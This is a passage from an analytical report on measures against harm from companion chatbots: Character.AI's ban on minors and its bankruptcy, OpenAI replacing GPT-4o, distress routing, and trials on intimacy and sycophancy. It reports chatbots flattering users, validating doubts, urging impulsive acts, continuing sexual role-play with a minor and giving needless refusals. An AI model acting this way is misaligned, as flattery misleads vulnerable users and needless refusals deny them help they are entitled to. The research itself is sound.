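The ban removed all four hazards for the minors it reached, at least on this app, but it did not protect adults. Users lose the protection when they turn 18, even if they are no less vulnerable. If minors made up about 10% of the 20 million users, as SiliconANGLE reported, about 18 million people still had the same characters with the same design. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the ban a "good first step" but told Fortune that it left in place the features that foster emotional dependence in both adults and children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the move, but that there were doubts about broader harms.

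The 10% figure may also be too low. Blake and colleagues read 4,172 introductions on the Discord server and found that half came from people who gave their age as 13 to 17. A third gave no age, so teenagers made up about three-quarters of those who did. Forums attract keen young fans, which probably explains part of the gap between that share and the company's figure. The rest of the gap may come from minors who registered as adults, and the ban would miss them unless the company's new age checks caught them. Blake and colleagues say that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. In the introductions, 22 people said they were under 13, the minimum age for using the service.

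### What happened afterwards

No published study appears to have measured whether the minors who lost open-ended chat became safer, happier or more distressed, and there doesn't seem to be a public count of how many stopped using the app. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, put the website's traffic at about 184 million visits a month around the time of the ban. Comparing that figure with later traffic would reveal little about teenagers, because adults make most of the visits.

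The ban made a fairly good study possible. Users aged 17 lost the chats while users aged 18 kept them, and the two groups are otherwise much alike. With access to the company's records, researchers could have compared how much each group used the app before and after November 2025. They could also have used surveys to compare the groups' loneliness, sleep and contact with friends. Comparing the two groups would have given stronger evidence than comparing 17-year-olds alone before and after the ban, because school terms, news coverage and new apps affect both ages.

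The available evidence instead describes how some teenagers reacted. "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots," a 13-year-old said in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Another wrote on Reddit about crying for days, and a third described using the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were not available. These accounts show that some users felt a real loss, but not how common the feeling was, since teenagers who moved on easily had little reason to post about it.

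The grief also supports both sides of the argument. Someone who cries for days over losing a chatbot may have depended on it in the way critics of companion apps fear, but the loss still hurts someone the ban was meant to protect.

### Whether teenagers moved to other apps

The best evidence of displacement comes from journalism. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives after the ban, and smaller developers trying to attract them. One small platform it examined, Seewa.AI, let users upload photos, about a third of which were tagged "intimate". The man who runs the platform said its moderation tool had flagged one conversation out of thousands as possible child sexual abuse material, but the Bureau did not verify this. An expert told the Bureau that such platforms were "slipping through the cracks" of Britain's online safety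 law.

This shows that demand survived the ban and that less protected services were available to meet it, but not how many teenagers moved. Research on Reddit bans gives reason to be cautious about inferring that number. According to *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), when Reddit banned some well-known communities, a considerable number of users rebuilt them on a similar site called Voat. Its records include only people who kept the same username on both sites, so they don't show what share of users moved. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) warns that talk of moving is not the same as moving. After Reddit banned GreatAwakening, one of the communities studied, discussion of the policy rose modestly on Voat, but talk of direct migration did not clearly increase.

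Reddit communities are an imperfect comparison, because a forum is worth joining only if other people are there, whereas one person can move to a new chatbot alone. A Character.AI character is also easy to copy to another app, because its creator makes it largely by writing a name, a description and a greeting, though the new app's model may portray the character differently.

Attachment to a single character might still limit displacement, but the Discord posts suggest it wouldn't for many teenagers. Blake and colleagues found young people rotating through many characters as their moods and favourite shows changed, instead of keeping one companion. Such users could probably settle into another app quickly. Users in a long romance might not, but they hardly appear in the study, perhaps because they were too embarrassed to post.

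The effect of displacement depends on how many users move and how risky their new service is. Suppose that 100 teenagers lose access and 30 of them move to a service with twice the risk per user. Total risk falls to 60% of its original level, so the ban still helps, though much less than if everyone had stopped. The benefit disappears if 50 move, and if more than 50 do, the ban increases total risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

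### The case for removal

Gaia Bernstein, in Brookings' *From Bans to Recalls*, argues that a ban on companion chatbots for minors can work like a product recall, keeping the product away from them until the company shows that it is safe. Without a ban, families and researchers have to prove that the product is harming children while children go on using it.

The argument fits the current evidence fairly well, because nobody can yet measure the harm and good evidence could take years. A temporary ban also partly answers the objection that prohibition is disproportionate to the proven harm, because a company could end the ban by producing evidence.

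A recall, however, becomes a permanent ban unless there is a test the product can pass. For cigarette lighters, the test was whether a panel of young children could light them. There is no agreed equivalent for a companion chatbot that a 15-year-old may talk to every night for a year. Such a test would have to cover slow harms such as dependence as well as single bad replies, and it could not be done quickly.

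Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, also calls the popular companion platforms "Unacceptable" for under-18s, according to a presentation by its researcher Michael Robb. Many of Character.AI's own users were wary too. In March 2025 members of its Discord server organised a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use the app unsupervised, and about 4,000 people answered. The choices appear to have run from 13 to 17, and 57% picked 17. Only 6% picked 13, the age that the company's terms allowed in most countries. The poll isn't a fair sample of users, because the voters chose to take part and some were adults annoyed by filters that the company had tightened under legal pressure. Still, it suggests that some users shared the concern about minors.

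### What the ban took away

In the most detailed account of what teenagers stood to lose, Blake and colleagues found that 59% of the 2,110 under-18s who introduced themselves on the server had created at least one character. They then sorted 148 posts by young users into themes and found three broad reasons for using the app.

Some teenagers wanted comfort, such as reassurance from a cartoon character before a maths test. Others were experimenting, including a 14-year-old theatre lover who wrote a troupe of "unhinged" travelling actors and a teenager who developed a character's story until it filled three books. A third group used characters to work through their own lives, such as by creating a foster care agent or a therapist for a closeted transgender person. Many of the conversations were deliberately dark, and the researchers warn against treating every violent or sad scene as a sign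 of harm.

Stories can replace only part of open-ended chat. A teenager can still enjoy an adventure by choosing between branches of a plot, but writing a scene with a chatbot is closer to improvised theatre. Blake and colleagues argue that companies should design for the reasons young people have these conversations, instead of relying on simple age limits. They suggest mood check-ins, pauses during long sessions and links to human help.

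The study is good evidence that these uses exist, but does little to show that they help. It looked at enthusiasts on the company's forum and did not verify their ages or measure their writing or mental health. The researchers say it is unclear when seeking comfort turns into avoiding needed help. The suggested features would also rank lower in the hierarchy than a ban, and would have to work on conversations that existing filters already misclassify.

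Some users wanted limits on minors' chats rather than a ban. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes people who supported stronger protection for minors but objected to restrictions that treated sexual content as the only thing teenagers did with the apps. One of them recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Character.AI had tried roughly that, and the same study includes an account of a chatbot that continued a sexual role-play after the user said they were underage. Such limits are an attractive alternative to ending open-ended chat only if the safeguards are more reliable.

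In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that blanket bans cut children off from beneficial tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Unlike the targeted safeguards, transparency and parental controls sit low in the hierarchy, and they would probably miss teenagers whose parents have never heard of the app. The objection about lost benefits stands, but it would need better evidence of those benefits to outweigh the case for a temporary ban.

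### Abrupt removal as a possible harm

The users most at risk may also be the ones who most miss a companion when a company removes it. On the day of the announcement, Jain said that Character.AI had not addressed the psychological impact of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent.

Replika, another companion service, set a precedent in February 2023, when it removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Users flooded Reddit with posts about grief, betrayal and loss, according to *Me and My Bot* (2026), which quotes one as writing "It's hurting like hell." Blake and colleagues note that after a change of model, some Replika users said their companion had had a "lobotomy". They count such episodes among the foreseeable harms of a "launch and learn" approach, in which companies discover what a product does to people only after releasing it.

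The Replika case makes it plausible that removal can cause distress, but it doesn't show how long the distress lasts or whether it leads to anything worse. Replika's users kept a companion that seemed to have changed, while Character.AI's minors lost open-ended chat altogether, after four weeks' notice and a shrinking daily limit. It isn't obvious which is harder on users. The gradual withdrawal gave teenagers time to say goodbye and find other support, but also time to find another app. No one seems to have tested whether phasing out the chats helped.

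A safer way to remove open-ended chat might be to give users notice, let them keep their old stories, and put those who had been in crisis in direct contact with a person. These steps would not answer the objection about creative uses, but they would reduce the immediate harm of a ban. That harm is also likely to grow the longer minors have had access. A company that keeps minors out of open-ended chat from launch has nobody to cut off. NIOSH similarly notes that elimination is easiest while a process is still being designed.

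### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. It had settled several of the families' lawsuits earlier in the year. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, in its filings, the company named legal costs as a contributing cause but described the business as unsustainable even without them. That makes it hard to blame the company's failure on the ban, which removed about a tenth of its users.

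Ending open-ended chat for minors did not erase their past conversations, which could still be sold. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the company still held private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Some of those users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The records also included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale and asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations.

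Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction on 1 December. It had been formed the day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder. According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), a judge had required Character.AI to reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. Character.AI gave the price as more than $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

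Under the terms of the sale, the buyer will receive adults' accounts, characters and chat histories along with the platform, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. This meets the attorneys general's minimum request for the minors the company knows about, but the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as 25 would presumably go to the buyer with the adults' records. Known minors may lose their remaining characters and stories, a year after losing open-ended chat.

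In its announcement, Character.AI says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards but does not say whether the ban on open-ended chat for minors will continue. A factory that has redesigned a process to avoid a solvent would need new equipment to use the solvent again, whereas a chatbot's new owner could restore the old service by changing the software, unless the law or the court prevents it.

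## Substitution at OpenAI, which replaced GPT-4o

Substitution lets people have the same conversations, but with a model or product that is less likely to hurt them. OpenAI did this when it replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. It withdrew one version of GPT-4o in April 2025, replaced the whole model in August, brought it back within days after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

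### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model much more sycophantic, tending to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

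The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

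OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the update's sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Without such a test, it could not follow NIOSH's recommendation to compare the risks of a substitute with those of the original. Users also receive a new version automatically, even if it is worse.

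### From GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Old conversations opened in the new model, according to release notes quoted by Willison (2025). A day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. The company soon returned it to the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported.

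Free users could now use only the substitute, while paying users could still choose the old model. The Texas hospital made a similar compromise when it introduced safer needles but left the old ones within reach. The people who returned to GPT-4o were presumably those most attached to it, so the option may have reduced the benefit of substitution out of proportion to their number.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that newer models had gained warmth and creative ability, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was low partly because free users could not choose the model. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could be several hundred thousand people. Business and education customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April.

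OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure, but it was still a substitution. GPT-4o also remained available outside ChatGPT. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI withdrew the version closest to ChatGPT's from its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, but kept a version from November 2024. Another company could therefore still build a companion chatbot on GPT-4o.

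### Changing models within a chat

While subscribers still had GPT-4o, OpenAI began replacing it for individual messages. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), the company said that, regardless of which model the user had selected, it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. In its own tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

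Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that testing had begun. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Turley said that the system switched models message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster everyday model, and started sending these messages to it instead of to the reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant now handled them as well as the reasoning model, and more quickly.

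This routing is substitution within a single chat, because the user still gets a reply but a model that OpenAI considers safer writes it. It is also partly an engineering control, because software has to detect the distress. The routing restored some of the protection that OpenAI gave up when it brought GPT-4o back, since subscribers who had chosen the old model would get the newer one when their messages showed signs of a crisis.

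However, routing did little about dependence, because a user who never showed acute distress would have stayed with GPT-4o. In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which carry context into later conversations, but so far these cover only self-harm and harm to others. Routing also overrode a choice that people were paying for. In Wu's study of the protests, about 8% of the analysable posts were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes to how the model behaved.

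### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI published its main evidence for the new model in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each share would be about 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users. The 0.07% figure for possible psychosis or mania comes from the same announcement, and the three groups overlap.

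These estimates are rough because the signs are rare. If 15 users in 10,000 show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others adds about 10 false cases to the 15 real ones. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

The table shows how OpenAI measured the improvement in GPT-5's answers. An answer is undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines for such conversations.

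| Area | Fall in undesired answers in real use, from August GPT-5 to the updated model | Answers passing automated tests, August GPT-5 and updated model | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

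OpenAI's headline claim was a fall of 65–80% relative to an earlier version of GPT-5. The only comparison with GPT-4o came from psychiatrists and psychologists, who reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found smaller falls. Pairs of these experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the experts knew which model had produced each answer.

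The automated scores are the least convincing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that language models did the grading and that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Almost any new model would probably do better on its predecessor's known failures, even if it had as many weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it published only the percentage reductions in bad answers, so outsiders can't tell how many remain.

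### Whether the new model was safer

The first version of GPT-5 may not have been safer than GPT-4o. Landymore reported for Futurism that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that it gave more dangerous responses than GPT-4o, especially about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. If so, some of the progress that OpenAI announced in October only reversed a decline in safety in August.

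Princeton researchers made a more realistic comparison in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). Student assistants copied messages by hand between ChatGPT and a second AI model, which played a user drawn towards delusions or conspiracy theories. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns with each model being compared. Two people graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

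GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The two models suggested help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, and GPT-5 more as the conversation went on, when the user was likely to need it more. GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per reply. The sample was small and the graders agreed only moderately, but grading alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, and the result held whichever grader the researchers used.

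They also ran the same scenarios through the API, which most researchers use because it is easy to automate. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as in the ChatGPT app, and it suggested help only one-fortieth as often. Routing may explain part of this gap, because some app replies that appeared to come from GPT-4o could have come from GPT-5. The app may also use different instructions and filters.

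GPT-5, accessed through the API, showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in mid-August, but by early October the ratio had roughly reversed. This fits OpenAI's account of its October update and supports the suspicion that the August version was a poor substitute. It also means that a safety result for a named model can be out of date within weeks.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, found a trade-off between recognising a crisis and avoiding unsafe advice. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on GPT-4o and on GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5. The average score for recognising a crisis was 8.41 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the average for avoiding unsafe advice was 9.70 for GPT-4o and 9.28 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis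 score dropped to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

All the scores came from an automated tool sold by the first author's company, and nobody had yet validated it against human experts. The substitution does not look regrettable on these numbers, because the average loss was small and the gain was largest where a mistake could be most dangerous. The panic result suggests that a model can improve at one part of a safety problem and get worse at another.

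Together, the tests make it likely that the October version of GPT-5 was less hazardous than GPT-4o. None of them followed real users, so they can't show whether suicide attempts, psychotic episodes or dependence became less common. OpenAI could have learned more by switching a random group of users a few weeks before the rest and comparing how often each group later showed signs of crisis. It has since retired GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 too, and the same question applies to every replacement.

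### What attached users lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the August 2025 protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many also objected to having no choice, and Lai argues that this turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights.

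The posts came from only 381 accounts, but complaints on Reddit had a similar emphasis. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found emotional engagement in at least 406 of 1,332 complaints (30.5%) about GPT-5 in the week after its release. An earlier estimate put emotional engagement at only 1.8% of ChatGPT use. People in emotional relationships with the model were a small minority, but they seem to have felt the change much more than others.

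Wu followed the campaign to the end of March 2026, using a language model to sort 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or continuity of the relationship, and 28% argued that no other model was equivalent. These users lost something even if GPT-5 answered every question better, because a companion's personality may be the reason someone talks to it, whereas a safer solvent only has to clean the part.

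OpenAI probably made the loss worse by how it managed the change. During the launch of GPT-5, it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, then removed the model in August without a transition period. In 2026, despite Altman's promise, it gave 15 days' notice for GPT-4o. A few months later it gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, another older model.

### Colder answers and other providers

Many users described GPT-5 as cold. Keeman and Keeman dispute that it lost any empathy, because all the models they tested scored between 8.73 and 8.83 on that measure. But a scale on which every model scores nearly nine out of ten may not be sensitive enough to detect what users noticed, and they tested the models through the API, where GPT-4o behaves differently. OpenAI accepted that some people preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In January 2026, it also acknowledged that ChatGPT still gave unnecessary refusals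 and "overly cautious or preachy responses", which could drive away someone who needs help.

OpenAI responded by making the substitute more like GPT-4o. Within a week of GPT-5's launch, Altman promised to make it warmer, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* (2025). By early 2026 users could pick a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These options may keep people from leaving for a riskier service, but they could also bring back part of the hazard if warmth itself encourages sycophancy or dependence. Researchers have begun to run experiments on whether it does.

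Nobody appears to have counted how many users left for other providers. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another service or reaching GPT-4o through the API. That is weak evidence that few people moved, because the study covered posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which people happy with another service had little reason to use.

### Therapy chatbots as substitutes

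Someone who confides in a general chatbot could instead use one built for therapy. The best-known of these is Therabot, which more than 70 specialists spent about 100,000 hours refining, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. *The Digital Mirror* describes a randomised trial of Therabot that Heinz and colleagues published in 2025. Its 210 participants were adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. One group used Therabot for four weeks while the other stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms of eating disorders fell more in the Therabot group, and the difference remained at eight weeks.

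Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can show that it is better than nothing, but not that it is better or safer than ChatGPT. For this reason, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for trials against an active alternative. The same limit applies to trials of earlier therapy chatbots such as Woebot. In a two-week trial described in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, Woebot reduced students' depression by about 0.44 standard deviations more than written information did.

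*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ChatMind, a therapy app, with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The study randomly assigned 147 adults to use ChatMind, have ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, or receive no treatment. After three weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT, relative to no treatment. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, and neither had a clear effect on anxiety or well-being.

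The pilot was too small to prove that the two relieve symptoms equally well, but it gives no reason to expect a therapy chatbot to do better. The argument for substitution would then rest on safety. ChatMind detected language about self-harm and directed people to helplines, while the ChatGPT group relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards. No group had a reported safety incident, but this is weak evidence. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, 60 ChatGPT users would produce about 0.3 cases of suicidal planning in three weeks, and the researchers had excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. A trial would need many thousands of participants, or people at much higher risk, to show which product handles a crisis better.

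People also have to keep using the safer product. Only 17 of the 44 people given ChatMind completed all nine sessions, compared with 38 of the 60 given ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatMind's sessions were more structured and sometimes longer. A therapy app protects only people who choose it over the general chatbot already on their phone, a choice that OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o did not require.

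## Experiments that make chatbots less flattering or less intimate

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 measured only what the model wrote. Several research teams have studied the effects on users by randomly assigning volunteers to chatbots that differ in one trait, such as how warmly they talk or how readily they agree, and comparing the groups. In these experiments, the chatbot's behaviour affected how attached people felt and how they judged their own conduct. None of the longer trials found that a less intimate or less flattering chatbot improved users' mental health.

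Reducing a hazardous trait falls between substitution and an engineering guard, a little like using a weaker solution of the same solvent. Retraining a model to flatter less and giving everyone the new version is close to substitution, while keeping the old model and adding software that strips the flattery from each reply is closer to a guard. In both cases, users are protected without having to decide to use the protection.

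### Turning intimacy up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial. The researchers built a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding it made Meta's Llama 3.1 behave more like a friend, for example by expressing feelings, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in the relationship. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The team used five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (most intimate), with the unaltered model at 0.

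The 2,028 participants were British adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The experiment also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two friendlier settings with the two colder ones. Most outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

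| Outcome | Friendlier minus colder |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

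The colder versions therefore produced less attachment, and users found them just as helpful. But attachment is only a step on the way to harm, and the colder versions did not leave people any healthier. The trial was large enough to give a narrow 95% interval for emotional health, from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so any average effect over four weeks was probably tiny.

An average can hide a minority who do badly. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who liked the chatbot less as the month went on but were increasingly sad to leave it, a pattern that resembles early dependence. They found it in 23% of participants. It was about four percentage points more common among people given a friendlier version than among those given a colder one, or one extra case for every 23 people. When they compared friendly chatbots discussing personal matters with cold ones discussing policy, the difference was one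 extra case for every 11 people. These categories come from trends in a few ratings, and the team used a one-sided test, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The results are therefore an early sign of risk, not a count of addicted users.

Attachment peaked at an intimacy level of +0.5 and fell at +1, perhaps because people found the most effusive version off-putting. Unlike diluting a solvent, toning down an extremely gushing companion might therefore increase the hazard by making the companion more attractive. A company would have to go well past the peak to reduce the hazard. The team estimated that the median model released in 2025 would sit at about +0.28, below the peak.

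For some outcomes, the subject of the conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of the friendlier settings. It also made emotional health slightly worse, by 0.06 SD. These results give some support for limiting the kinds of conversation a companion will hold, as Character.AI did for minors, as well as adjusting its tone. However, people who want to talk about their worries are unlikely to accept a policy debate instead.

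Making a chatbot too cold could also hurt the people a company means to protect. Friendlier versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, by 2.5 points, although this benefit shrank over the month. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial, 15.8% of those using the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

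The trial is also limited because the vector changed more than intimacy. In separate tests over a slightly wider range, from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the model agreeing with participants.

Steering may also be useful as a safeguard. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, such as by talking like a close friend, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, although the team tested this only at the extreme settings. NIOSH wants engineering controls that users cannot modify, and a limit inside the model comes closer to that than a written instruction does.

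### Trials with little or no effect

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or voice and to have different types of conversation. In the revised version of the paper, none of these assignments had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and contact with other people.

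People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. The trial didn't randomize how much people used the chatbot, so it can't separate these explanations. If heavy use is the cause, limiting time would help more than changing the chatbot's voice.

Comparisons with other activities have also found little effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the view that companion chatbots are inherently addictive, although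 a trial of 183 people could easily miss an effect confined to a few of them.

Such results also weaken the case for warmth. If a companion chatbot relieved loneliness much better than a word game, users would lose something valuable when it was made colder. De Freitas and other researchers have found that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness, which they attribute to feeling heard. But in a preregistered comparison by Li and colleagues, a highly supportive chatbot relieved loneliness less than a randomly chosen human peer did, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

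### Flattering advice

Sycophancy has clearer effects than intimacy, at least on what people think right after a conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. The researchers gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

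The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not automatically take their side. Those who used the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points, or about 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

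The other two experiments found effects up to about twice as large on feeling in the right (2.07 and 1.55 points) and more than twice as large on willingness to make amends (1.34 and 1.04 points). They used imaginary disputes, and people may be easier to sway about those. Even the real conflicts were fairly minor because the team avoided subjects that might distress participants, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title. All three experiments measured intentions after one exposure, so they can't show whether anyone failed to apologise.

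The comparison in the imaginary disputes also overstates what a company could achieve by removing flattery. The alternative reply told people they were in the wrong, so part of the effect comes from criticism rather than the lack of praise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this problem by adding a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second AI step removed any remaining praise from each of its replies, which is a small-scale engineering control. All the chatbots ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the version OpenAI left available to other companies.

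Their main trial assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group came 0.37 points closer on a seven-point scale to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice (0.19 SD). They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 points against 5.70 for the neutral group (0.20 SD).

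Both effects are small by the usual convention. The sycophantic and neutral groups spent the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday use might have weaker effects. But the effects might be stronger over longer periods or with the many commercial products that remember their users, since the study lasted only three weeks and its chatbots forgot each conversation afterward. A shift of 0.2 SD could still matter across hundreds of millions of people, but nobody knows whether it grows, fades or stays the same.

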